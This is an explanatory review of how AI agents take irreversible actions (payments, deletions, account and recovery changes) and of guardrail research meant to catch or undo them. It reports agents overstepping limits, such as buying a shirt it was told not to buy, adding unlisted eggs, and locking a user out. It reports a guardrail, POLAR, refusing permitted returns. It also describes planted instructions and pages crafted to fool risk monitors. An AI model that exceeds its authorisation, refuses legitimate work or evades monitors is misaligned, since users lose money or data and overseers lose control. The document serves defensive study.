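These disputes are difficult partly because no one company can see the whole event. Aashis Luitel illustrates this in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) with an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

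An access token can permit an agent to do more than the user has asked, which is easy to miss. When a user connects an agent to a shop, the shop typically issues a token, a piece of data that the agent's software presents with each request. The user may have approved that connection weeks earlier, but the token remains valid for checkout even if today's instruction is only to search. The shop never receives the instruction, so it can't check a purchase against it.

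Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to connect these records. AP2 uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what someone has agreed to. A signature lets other companies check who made the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. In the original design, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

1. The user asks the agent for a product, and the agent finds one at a participating shop.
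2. The shop draws up the final cart, with the items, price and delivery details, and signs it. This commits the shop to those terms.
3. The user reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key stored on the user's device. The result is a Cart Mandate, and signing it is the user's approval of that exact purchase.
4. A separate Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the user was present.
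5. If someone later disputes the charge, the parties can compare the signed cart with what the shop charged and delivered.

A user who will be away signs an Intent Mandate beforehand. It sets out what the agent may buy and conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time, and it includes the agent's plain-language restatement of the request. If an offer meets the conditions, the agent can buy without asking the user again, though the shop can still require the user to confirm.

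These records are enough to settle some important questions about a purchase made through AP2. A shop that charged $60 for a cart signed at $30 would have no defence. An agent that bought something after its Intent Mandate expired would have exceeded its authority, and the bank could confirm this without relying on the user's word.

The shirt is a harder case because most shops accept ordinary orders with a saved card, and an agent that works through the screen can place one. A shop that accepted only AP2 purchases would refuse the order, since an instruction not to buy produces no mandate. AP2 has no record of an ordinary card purchase. The missing mandate would show only that the user had not approved the purchase through AP2, and the user might have approved it another way.

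Luitel argues that the user's restriction must be passed along with the task. The agent's provider would turn the request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the user would approve those limits before the agent began. At checkout, the retailer would check the order against the signed limits and refuse it, even if the agent's token allowed purchases. This would prevent the purchase instead of helping to assign blame for it, but only at retailers that perform the check.

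A signature also does not prove that the user noticed what was in the cart. In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs after an agent added them to his groceries, though eggs were not on his list. According to the agent's messages, quoted in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), the agent filled the cart and Smith himself checked out. In AP2, Smith would have signed a Cart Mandate listing the 72 eggs, which would have been sound evidence that he approved the order and would have weakened his claim for a refund.

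Intent Mandates carry the opposite risk, because the user signs before anyone knows what the agent will find. "A warm coat under $200" permits many coats that the user would hate. The mandate may show that the purchase fell within the limits even though the user sincerely believes that the agent misunderstood. AP2 preserves evidence for such a dispute, but the card networks' rules and the law determine who bears the loss.

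Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's delegation. The owner of the unwanted shirt would need a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer's and payment service's records, but Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require one.

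### Deletions

Deletion often takes two steps. The first moves an item to a trash folder, from which the user can restore it. The second removes it permanently, when someone empties the trash or the retention period ends. Emptying the trash is therefore the more dangerous commit action, even though it looks like routine cleanup.

Retention periods for deleted items are far longer than those for messages. Gmail, Google Drive and personal OneDrive accounts keep deleted items for 30 days, and Apple's Photos app keeps deleted pictures for about as long. Google Photos keeps backed-up pictures in the trash for 60 days, and work or school OneDrive accounts keep deleted files for 93 days by default. A user who checks an agent's work once a week would have time to reverse most mistaken deletions.

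An agent can eliminate that time by emptying the trash. An agent told to free up space has a good reason to do this, because items in the trash usually still count towards a storage limit. Some commands bypass the trash. Gmail's programming interface has one function that moves a message to the trash and another that deletes it immediately and permanently. On a Mac or Linux computer, the `rm` command deletes a file without putting it in the trash. If a user tells an agent to "delete the old invoices", whether the user can recover them could therefore depend on which function the agent calls.

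A synchronised folder keeps the same contents on every device, so deleting a file on one device deletes it on the others. If an agent deletes photos from an iPhone with iCloud Photos turned on, they also disappear from the user's iPad, Mac and iCloud library, which the user may have thought held spare copies.

A backup preserves an earlier state and does not follow later deletions. Many people have less backed up than they think. Apple's iCloud Backup leaves out photos that already sync through iCloud Photos, so restoring the phone from it will not bring back deleted ones. A backup on a separate disk would bring them back if it was made before the deletion and the software has not since replaced it with a newer one.

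Restoring a large deletion also takes judgement. If an agent puts 2,000 emails in a trash folder that already holds 500 the user deleted on purpose, the user has to separate the two groups or restore everything. A list of what the agent deleted would make the emails easy to separate. Without one, the user may not notice a missing item until the retention period has passed.

Administrators of Google's paid workplace accounts can restore Gmail messages and Drive files for up to 25 days after they leave the trash, but personal accounts have no administrator who can do this.

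### Account changes

An account change takes effect when the user or agent taps Save or Confirm. Many changes, such as an app's language or notification frequency, are easy to reverse. Changes that affect other people, cost money or determine who can get into the account are harder to reverse.

Granting access is much like sending a message, because revoking it later does not take back what someone has already read or copied. Transferring ownership is more serious. The new owner of a Google Drive file controls who can use it, and the former owner needs the new owner's cooperation to get it back.

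Revoking an agent's access can also take longer than expected. One tester of Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account, according to a report that Vogel cites. The agent's service had either kept a copy of the data or not yet acted on the disconnection.

Subscriptions combine an account change with a payment. A user who cancels one by mistake can often restart it at no cost before the paid period ends. After that, the old price may no longer be available. An unwanted new subscription costs at least one payment unless the provider refunds it. In the EU, the 14-day right of withdrawal covers many online subscriptions, though the consumer may have to pay for the part already used.

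Account closure usually comes with a grace period. Facebook lets users cancel a deletion for 30 days, and Microsoft lets them choose a period of 30 or 60 days. Signing in again during that time can restore the account. Google specifies no fixed period, saying only that a user may be able to recover a recently deleted account. Closing an email account has wider effects, because other services send their password reset links there. A user who loses the mailbox may find out months later that it was the only way to regain access to a shopping account or a photo library.

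### Losing the means of recovery

Passwords and recovery details are unusual because the user needs them to undo other changes. A user can typically get back into an account with the password, a device that is already signed in, a recovery phone number, a recovery email address or, sometimes, printed backup codes. The user can reverse a change to any one of these as long as another still works.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "improve my account security". The agent sets a new password, which signs the user out on most other devices. It then removes an old phone number that seems outdated and replaces the recovery email address with a mistyped one. Each step is reversible when the agent takes it because the user still has another way into the account, but after the last step the user may have none. A guardrail that assessed each change separately could approve all three without detecting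 that together they could lock the user out. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme guards against this by requiring the agent to ask before any change to access or credentials.

If the agent generates the new password and saves it only in its working memory, compaction could erase it, as Summer Yue believed had happened to her instruction to wait. Storing the password in a password manager outside the agent avoids this problem.

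Thieves change recovery details to keep owners out of their accounts, and some of the defences providers use against this also help against an agent's mistakes. After a user changes the recovery phone number or email address on a Google account, Google may still offer to send codes to the old one for seven days. When Apple's Stolen Device Protection is active and the iPhone is away from familiar places, changing the account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and then a second scan. An agent cannot supply the scan, so the user is bound to find out about the attempted change.

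Some security features deliberately remove the provider's ability to recover an account. An Apple user who creates a recovery key, a 28-character code, turns off Apple's standard recovery process. If the user loses both the key and every trusted device, Apple cannot restore access. The feature protects against an impostor trying to talk Apple's staff into handing over the account. If an agent turned it on and failed to save the key, the account would keep working normally, and the user might learn of the mistake only after losing the phone.

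The table compares the four kinds of action. The windows are those that services commonly offer, and a particular service may offer less.

| Kind | Undo window | Who can reverse it | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 5 to 30 seconds before an email leaves; from 2 minutes to about two days to remove a chat message; none for SMS | The sender, within the window; afterwards, nobody can withdraw what the recipient has learned | Knowledge, screenshots, quoted replies, and promises on which the recipient has relied |
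| Payments | Until the shop collects the money or ships the goods; 14 days for many online purchases in the EU; almost none for instant transfers | The shop through a refund, the bank through a chargeback, or the recipient of a transfer by choice | Fees, return postage, lost prices, and disputes over whether the user authorised the purchase |
| Deletions | Often 30 to 93 days in the trash; none if the agent empties or bypasses it | The user from the trash or a backup; sometimes a workplace administrator | Permanent loss of unique data, on every synchronised device |
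| Account changes | Immediate for most settings; about 7 days for some old recovery details; often 30 to 60 days after closure | The user, while one way into the account still works; afterwards only the provider, and sometimes nobody | Copies made by people who had access, lost subscription terms, and lockout from this and other accounts |

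## Recognising an irreversible action before it is taken

To stop an irreversible action, a guardrail has to recognise the commit action before the agent takes it, and a button's label may not be enough to identify it. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives two examples from Dropbox. Tapping "Delete link" only opens a confirmation dialog, while tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately.

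A tap is commit-ambiguous if the screen beforehand does not show whether the tap will take effect immediately or only open another step. For example, a share button may act at once, while "Delete link" in the same app opens a confirmation dialog. A guardrail designed for apps that always ask for confirmation will let an unwanted share go through. If the guardrail instead treats both buttons as final, it will stop the agent at "Delete link", when it could safely have waited for the dialog. Memorising how each app behaves is a poor solution, because confirmation steps vary between versions of an app and between tasks within it.

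Stopping one tap early does little harm if the user never asked for the deletion, but stopping much earlier can ruin a legitimate task. In one recording from MobileRisk, another benchmark, an agent clears a phone's storage. The benchmark labels step 7 as the start of the risk, but the agent's tap on "Show all items" at that step only changes the list on the screen. The agent accepts the removal at step 28, so a guardrail trained to block at the labelled step would interrupt the task 21 steps before the removal.

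### Labels declared by tool makers

When an agent calls apps directly instead of pressing on-screen buttons, the developer of each tool can declare what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides optional labels for this, called hints. A developer can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or open-world (dealing with outside parties or systems). Under the MCP specification, software should not trust these hints unless it trusts their source.

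Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and compared the results with their draft registry. They used these rules:

- A read-only tool goes in R0.
- Any other open-world tool goes in R4.
- Of the remaining tools, destructive ones go in R3 and the rest in R1.

No combination of hints gives R2, the compensable class, because no hint covers refunds or other ways to offset an effect. Comparable hints existed for 481 of the 536 tools, and the two classes differed for 118 of those 481 (24.5%). The hints gave the more cautious class for 85 tools and the less cautious one for 33.

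Some of these differences would change whether the agent asks the user before acting. If it must ask before anything in R2 or above, the hints and the registry disagree about 61 tools. For 41 of them, only the hints would require the agent to ask. An agent following the hints would run the other 20 without asking, including 14 that the registry classes as irreversible. Developers had marked ten of those 14 as read-only. Both labels can be accurate, because the registry counts disclosure as irreversible, and a tool can disclose information without changing the user's data. For other tools, one of the labels must be wrong, but the comparison cannot show which, because the registry is an unverified draft.

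A single label for a whole tool also hides differences between calls. A database tool may read one record or erase a whole table, depending on the command. The registry therefore includes rules that can lower a call's class based on its content, but only if the call matches a narrowly defined harmless form. Starting with SELECT, the usual word for reading from a database, is not enough, because the command may also contain a function that changes data. A call that the registry does not recognise goes in R4.

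### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

The risk of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Contacting an outside address is more worrying once the agent has read private data. Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard that, after the agent has read data, assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

The study replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how many times each policy would have asked for approval. The recordings came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, two benchmarks for agents that call tools. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered instructions planted to manipulate it, and the other 1,209 involved no attempt at manipulation.

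The researchers predicted that their guard would trigger fewer questions in the harmless runs than a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. It triggered slightly more, with 1,904 questions against the rule's 1,895, or about 1.6 per run for each. One likely reason is that few actions qualify as restorable, so a guard that triggers a question for every other action will do so for most changes.

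The guard did better against attacks. In 29 of the manipulated runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have asked about all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It covered the additional 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data to the site's owner. When the researchers treated page visits as ordinary reading, the guard's total fell to 18. A third policy, which asked only about high-severity calls, made just 1,087 requests in the harmless runs but covered only nine of the 29 attacks.

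A replay cannot show how a run would have continued if the user had refused, and these results come from one model. The results still suggest that sorting actions by reversibility alone will not spare users many questions.

### Asking a general-purpose model

An agent that works through the screen has no declared labels, so a guardrail must predict an action's effects from what is visible. The simplest method is to show a general-purpose model the screens and ask it. Zhang and colleagues at Apple and the University of Washington tested this with five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores are out of date, but they show how the wording of the prompt affects the answer.

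Each model received the sequence of screens, as images or as a text list of buttons and other elements, and a description of the intended action. It then had to rate the action's impact as minimal, moderate or significant. The researchers tried four prompts. The first contained only the question, the second added their taxonomy of effects, the third added worked examples, and the fourth also asked the model to reason step by step.

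GPT-4 with images improved from 25.8% correct with the plain question to 58.4% with the fullest prompt, the best score in the test. The taxonomy did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 56.0% without it and 55.0% with the fullest prompt. Annotators had rated 49.3% of the 209 recordings as moderate, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have scored only nine points below the best result.

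The researchers tested how well models judged reversibility on a larger set of recordings. The best model chose the annotators' label 67.1% of the time, and GPT-4 with images did so about 55% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, since the annotators often disagreed with one another about reversibility.

The models often overestimated an action's impact. GPT-4, for example, rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty. Zhang and colleagues at Apple suggest that the model may have rated it that way simply because it was a deletion. A guardrail with this fault would prompt users with many needless questions.

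### Training a classifier on labelled actions

Another approach is to train a model on many actions whose effects people have labelled. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators explored 193 websites, spending up to an hour on each, and labelled 4,939 actions. Typing a review without submitting it counted as safe. Adding an item to a cart counted as low-risk, because it has a minor effect that the user can reverse. Sending an email, deleting an account or booking a test drive counted as high-risk.

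The high-risk label covers "significant or irreversible" effects, so WebGuard does not test irreversibility alone. Annotators who could not tell what a button would do could press it and revise the label afterwards, whereas a guardrail receives only the page before the action, either as a screenshot with a box around the chosen element or as text describing the page's structure.

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 37% to 80% of labels correct, and the share of high-risk actions it found rose from 20% to 76%. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, much larger models of the time, did worse without this training, each finding at most 55% of the high-risk actions in any part of the test.

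The trained model was weaker on unfamiliar kinds of website. It found 90.2% of high-risk actions on new sites whose category had appeared in training. It found only 66.8% on social media and entertainment sites, where people post publicly. The researchers had left both categories out of training. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low for financial or legal commitments, since one risky action in 20 would get past the guardrail.

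The false alarms often came from ambiguity like that of the Dropbox buttons. The models rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it does not necessarily place an order. They also rated intermediate steps of a US passport application as high-risk, although only the final "Submit" button files it. Their ratings appear to reflect the wording of a button or the seriousness of the task rather than the effect of the click.

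These results do not show how often the guardrail would interrupt a user in practice. The annotators looked for actions that change something, and more than a fifth of the actions they labelled were high-risk. High-risk actions are rarer in an agent's ordinary work, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Comparing the action with the request

WebGuard's model receives the page and the proposed action but not the user's request, so it gives the same rating to an email the user dictated and one the agent decided to send. MobileGrail, a guardrail model, also receives the request. It is small enough to run on a phone, so screenshots of messages and payments do not have to go to a server. For each proposed action, it decides whether the action is unsafe and whether to block it.

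MobileGrail classes an action as "unsafe" if it would exceed what the user authorised or break a safety rule. Deleting a photo without permission is unsafe by this definition, even if the user can recover it from the trash. A designer who wants to treat irreversible actions differently would therefore also need a separate way to judge whether an action can be reversed.

The two decisions differ in timing. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Daniel $30, and the agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp at step 2. At step 6 it selects a contact with a different number, and at step 7 it enters the amount. At step 8 it taps "Send", which opens a confirmation dialog, and at step 9 it taps "Confirm", which transfers the money. Only step 9 is unsafe, because the earlier steps move no money. But the mistake is visible from step 6, so the guardrail may block the agent from then on, and must do so by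 step 9 at the latest. Because "Send" is commit-ambiguous, the scoring also accepts an "unsafe" verdict at step 8.

To catch this mistake, the guardrail must retain the number from step 2. MobileGrail receives only the current screen and up to three earlier steps, so it also keeps a short written record of the task and updates it at every step. One field in the record lists what the user authorised, and a second lists instructions or actions that were not authorised. An instruction planted in an email goes in the second field, which makes the model less likely to treat it later as the user's own. A third field lists completed operations, so that the guardrail can detect when the agent is about to send the same report twice.

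The researchers set up 32 apps, 22 of them simulated, in which they could record exactly what each tap changed and so identify the commit action from its effect. They kept nine apps out of training to test MobileGrail on unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model, first wrote example judgments for MobileGrail to imitate. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusted the timing. MobileGrail gained two points for blocking a harmful commit action and lost two for missing it. Outside the period in which blocking was justified, it gained one point for letting the agent continue and lost one for blocking it. Within that period but before the commit action, neither choice affected the score.

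The test, MobileVeto, contains 210 recordings with violations. Each has a harmless counterpart in which the agent performs the same operation legitimately, usually because the user asked for it.

| Model | Violations judged unsafe and blocked at the commit action | Violations with a block before it was justified | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
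| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 80.7% | 35.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, prompted | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail, trained from Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |

Training removed most of the small model's false alarms, but MobileGrail still allowed 20.3% of the harmful commit actions. Gemini allowed 3.4%, which suggests that general-purpose models have improved considerably since the Apple experiment, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Gemini had an advantage over MobileGrail because its prompt included rules for particular apps, while MobileGrail's contained only general ones.

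MobileGrail did about as well on apps it had not seen in training (76.0%) as on familiar ones (76.7%). This is encouraging, but the same team built both sets of apps, and real apps may differ more from one another.

A smaller experiment shows how much the request matters. In each of its 35 pairs of steps, the agent performed the same action once with authorisation and once without. To get a pair right, the guardrail had to allow the authorised step and block the other. A version with the full task record got 22 pairs right, while a version without the authorisation fields got seven.

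MobileGrail also worked as a live guardrail. It cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 on 110 tasks from GhostEI-Bench, which places malicious content on the agent's screen. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because the agent received an explanation after each block and could carry on with the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts interrupted attacks as partly successful.

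A compressed version with shorter reasoning, running on a high-end phone chip (the Snapdragon 8 Elite), took a median of 4.7 seconds per action. That adds about a minute and a half to a 20-step task.

### Searching for a way back

The classifiers above learn from labels that people or other models supply. Some earlier research in reinforcement learning tried to learn reversibility from experience alone. In 2021 work by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, cited by Kang and colleagues, a model looks at two situations from a recorded run and predicts which came first. The easier the order is to predict, the less likely the change is to be reversible. A broken vase never becomes whole again, so the whole vase must have come first, but it is hard to tell whether a door was open or closed first because doors open and close repeatedly.

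On a phone, this signal could mislead a guardrail because it reflects how often people reverse a change rather than whether they can. For example, people rarely move archived emails back to the inbox, so a model could easily predict which state came first, even though one tap would reverse the change.

Kang and colleagues' guardrail, POLAR, looks for the remedy directly. A human author first lists, for each tool that changes something, which other tools can undo it or compensate for it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR proceeds as follows:

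1. It works out the current state from the service's database and the calls the agent has already made.
2. It searches the list for steps that would reverse the proposed call, and checks whether their conditions hold in the current state.
3. It combines these steps into an undo sequence and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

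POLAR accepts a compensating step with a loss weight of up to 0.2 if the author is fully confident in the entry. A refusal comes with a specific reason, such as a missing undo step, which a developer can check and correct.

The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six agent models. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest models' scores fell. On the shop tasks, one strong model, gpt-oss-120B, dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

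POLAR's refusals may explain the poor shop results. It often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the shop's own system, though customers may well have asked for them. Such effects accounted for 47.7% of its 1,745 refusals. In almost all the others, it had found no complete undo sequence.

The airline gains may not come from POLAR's search for a remedy. A further test restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's list had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, but one model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. Refusing almost everything therefore worked about as well as searching for a remedy. The task score also does not measure prevented harm, so these results do not show that POLAR can identify irreversible actions.

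POLAR does not test its undo sequences either, and a listed sequence may fail in some situations. Waghmare and Sufi found an example in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Their registry rated Git's command for saving a version as restorable, and the documented undo normally worked. During a merge of two versions, however, the undo restored the files but lost the record of the unfinished merge.

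### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Many guardrails produce a score and stop the agent when it reaches a threshold. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep the average loss below a chosen target.

CORA's first model reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or abandon the action. The loss for each proposed step is:

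*L*(τ) = 1 if the step is harmful and *s* ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

A loss of 1 means a missed case. Raising the threshold lets more steps through, so the loss can only stay the same or rise. In CORA, "harmful" includes steps that contradict the user's goal or advance an unsafe outcome, but the method works equally well with another label, such as "irreversible and not requested".

To set the threshold, the designer collects *n* labelled steps that played no part in training, known as calibration cases. The rule is to choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

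(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R*(τ) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *R*(τ) is the average loss on the calibration cases, *B* is the largest possible loss on one step, and α is the target. CORA uses this rule with *B* = 1.

Suppose there are 199 calibration cases and the target is 5%. If *k* harmful steps score at or below the threshold, and so are missed, the observed loss is *k*/199 and the left side becomes (*k* + 1)/200. This is exactly 5% with nine missed steps and 5.5% with ten, so the designer must lower the threshold until no more than nine are missed.

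The extra 1 stands for the next step. If the designer could see the outcomes of all 200 steps, including that one, they could choose a threshold that kept the average loss at or below 5%. The next step's expected loss would then also be at most 5%, provided it is no different in kind from the other 199. The designer can't see the next step's outcome, so the rule counts it as a miss, the worst case, which can only make the threshold stricter.

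Because of the *B* term, a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration cases even with no misses, and a 1% target needs at least 99. The rule is stricter when one mistake can cause a larger loss. For example, if one mistake can cost up to $500 and the target is an average loss of $3 per step, the observed losses across 199 cases can total at most $100. If the possible loss from one mistake has no limit, the rule offers no guarantee.

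### What the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% target ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their loss definition supports a weaker claim, because it averages over every step the agent proposes, including those the guardrail stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 steps, the guardrail lets 200 through, and 10 of those are harmful. The loss is 1%, but 5% of the actions the agent takes are harmful.

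A loose limit on the share of steps that cause harm may be met without any guardrail. If only 20 of every 1,000 proposed steps are harmful, allowing every step gives a rate of 2%, which already meets a 5% target. The target needs to be well below the rate at which the agent proposes harmful steps. Because it applies to each step rather than each task, a 1% target could still allow an average of one harmful action in every five 20-step tasks.

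The guarantee covers the threshold but not what happens to the steps the threshold stops. In one experiment with a 5% target, 2.42% of steps were harmful actions that went ahead. In another, which used the same threshold but focused on the second model, the figure was 5.67%, above the target. The paper does not explain the difference, but more steps went ahead in the second experiment, so the second model may have released some that the threshold had stopped.

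On MobileRisk, CORA flagged 76.5% of the risky cases but also 53.9% of the safe ones. Conformal risk control can choose a sensible threshold for the scores, but it cannot improve how well they separate harmful steps from harmless ones. If the scores separate the two poorly, a strict risk target will produce many false alarms.

### When apps or tasks change

The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the next step is equally likely. The assumption fails if the designer calibrates the guardrail on shopping apps and the user then connects a bank. The scores may be less accurate for banking screens, and the designer could not detect this from the 199 shopping cases. A new language or a redesigned app can cause the same problem.

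Steps from the same task also tend to resemble one another, so 199 steps from ten tasks contain less information than 199 from separate tasks. Feng and colleagues keep each task's steps together when they divide their data, so near-copies of the calibration cases don't appear in the test. The steps within a task are still not independent.

Feng and colleagues' partial remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the user's activity. If banking makes up 2% of the calibration cases but 10% of what a user's agent does, each banking case counts five times as much, up to a fixed limit. They do not claim that this fully restores the guarantee. Reweighting can't help with an app that is missing from the calibration cases, because there are no cases to reweight. An attacker can also design a page to produce low risk scores, which makes the resulting steps unlike those in the calibration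 set.

Weighting by app corrects for how often the agent uses each app, but not for changes in what the app's buttons do. If an update removed the dialog after "Delete link", tapping the button would delete the link immediately. But the agent might use the app as often as before, and the screen before the tap could look the same. The guardrail would then give the tap the same score as when it only opened a dialog.

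## Undo, delay and repair

No guardrail catches every harmful action, so the user's loss also depends on how well someone can repair the damage. Designers have four ways to make repair easier or unnecessary:

- **Restore a saved state.** The software copies the data before the agent changes it, and puts this snapshot back if the agent makes a mistake.
- **Run an inverse action.** The agent performs the operation that exactly reverses its earlier one, such as moving an email from the trash back to the inbox.
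- **Compensate.** The agent offsets the effect with a further step, such as asking for a refund.
- **Hold the action.** The software keeps the action in a queue or a draft. Nothing has happened yet, so cancelling it leaves nothing to repair.

A snapshot works even if nobody knows exactly what the agent changed, but it can restore only data that the software can overwrite. An inverse action doesn't need a full copy, but the agent must identify the operation that reverses the mistake and often needs the earlier value too.

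| Kind | Saved state | Inverse action | Compensation | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Restores only the sender's copy | None once someone has read the message | A correction or an apology | A draft, or delayed sending |
| Payments | No use, because other companies hold the records | Cancelling before the shop collects the money | A refund, sometimes minus a fee | A full basket, or a scheduled transfer |
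| Deletions | A backup made before the deletion | Restoring the item from the trash | Recreating the content as closely as possible | A list of items to delete later |
| Account changes | A saved copy of the settings, if the service accepts it back | Switching the setting back | Revoking access and warning the people affected | A change that waits before taking effect |

Holding an action before carrying it out is the only design that can fully prevent the effects of all four kinds of action. Gmail's Undo Send, for example, holds an email for up to 30 seconds. But a hold helps only if someone checks the action before the hold ends, and a user who is asleep won't check within 30 seconds. A longer hold may make the user miss a low price or the last table at a restaurant. A hold that lasts until the user approves the action is the same as a confirmation.

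### The saga pattern

Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga pattern for databases pairs each step of a long operation with a compensating step. If the steps are *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and their compensations are *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on, an operation that fails after step *j* runs as follows:

*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>j</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

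The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a folder and then moves a document into it, undoing those steps means moving the document out before deleting the folder, or the document will be deleted too.

Suppose a user has a $300 hotel booking with free cancellation and asks an agent to switch to a cheaper hotel. The agent reserves a room, pays $250, emails the new address to the user's companion and deletes the old booking. It then tries to add the user's dog to the reservation, but the new hotel doesn't take dogs. The agent unwinds the steps, starting with the last one it completed:

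| Completed step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the old booking | Book the old hotel again | The room now costs $340 |
| Emailed the companion | Send a correction | The companion has read both emails and may have acted on the first |
| Paid $250 | Ask for a refund | The hotel keeps a $25 fee |
| Reserved the new room | Cancel the reservation | A cancelled reservation in the hotel's records |

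The user is back in the old hotel but $65 poorer, and the companion may have arranged a lift to the wrong address.

The reverse order also protects the user here, because the agent finds out whether the old hotel still has a room before it cancels the new reservation. If the old hotel is full, the compensation fails, and trying again won't help as it would after a dropped connection. The agent should then stop, keep the new reservation and tell the user, who may prefer finding a dog sitter to having no room.

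A better order of steps would have avoided the loss. If the agent had asked about the dog before paying, it would have had only an unpaid reservation to cancel. It could also have kept the email in drafts and the old booking in place until the new hotel had agreed to everything. Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging tasks so that irreversible steps come late. This isn't always possible. If a trip needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable room, the agent has to book one first, and the user bears the risk that the other sells out.

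### How far back to go

An agent may also have to unwind its work because the user has changed the request, the case that Zhai and colleagues' theory covers. Besides reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, the theory has a class for actions that change nothing. It describes a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or are reversible) / (all tools available for the task)

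The ratio ρ is the share of an agent's tools that only read data or make reversible changes, so an agent with seven such tools out of ten has a ratio of 0.7. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions that are hard to undo. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts the tools an agent has rather than how often it uses them. If an agent has one tool for searching and one for paying, its ratio is 0.5, and the formula predicts an average of at least 10.5 hard-to-undo actions in a run of 21 steps. But if the agent searches 20 times and pays once, only the payment is hard to undo. The ratio is more useful for comparing sets of tools than for predicting how many hard-to-undo actions a run will contain.

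When the user revises a request, the algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new version. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for what came after, and continues from there. Going further back requires more compensation and discards more work, so returning to the latest point that removes the conflict minimizes both.

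The proof compares only different points to return to, and leaves out the option of correcting one action without undoing the later ones. In the hotel example, if the user objected only to the email, the algorithm would also try to restore the old booking, because the agent deleted it after sending the email. Correcting only the email would take less work. The published algorithm also runs its compensations from earliest to latest, the opposite order from a saga, so it would delete the document in the folder example.

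Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Runs with the algorithm averaged 3.07, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, and 1.99 for ignoring the revision. Starting again discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, and the algorithm only 0.8. The algorithm's low figure suggests that most revisions arrived right after the action they contradicted, so the experiment provides little evidence about undoing a long chain of actions.

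### Undoing mistakes on the screen

An agent that works through the screen has to notice a mistake before undoing it. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do both. In one exercise, the model saw the screens before and after an action and judged whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. In another, it chose from several options the action that would undo the previous one.

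After ordinary training for screen control, the model recognised only 22% of the actions that had not achieved their purpose, and chose the right undo action 40.7% of the time. Adding the new exercises to its training raised these figures to 94% and 93.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from the same period, chose the right undo action 95.7% of the time without the exercises, so the training matters most for models small enough to run on a phone.

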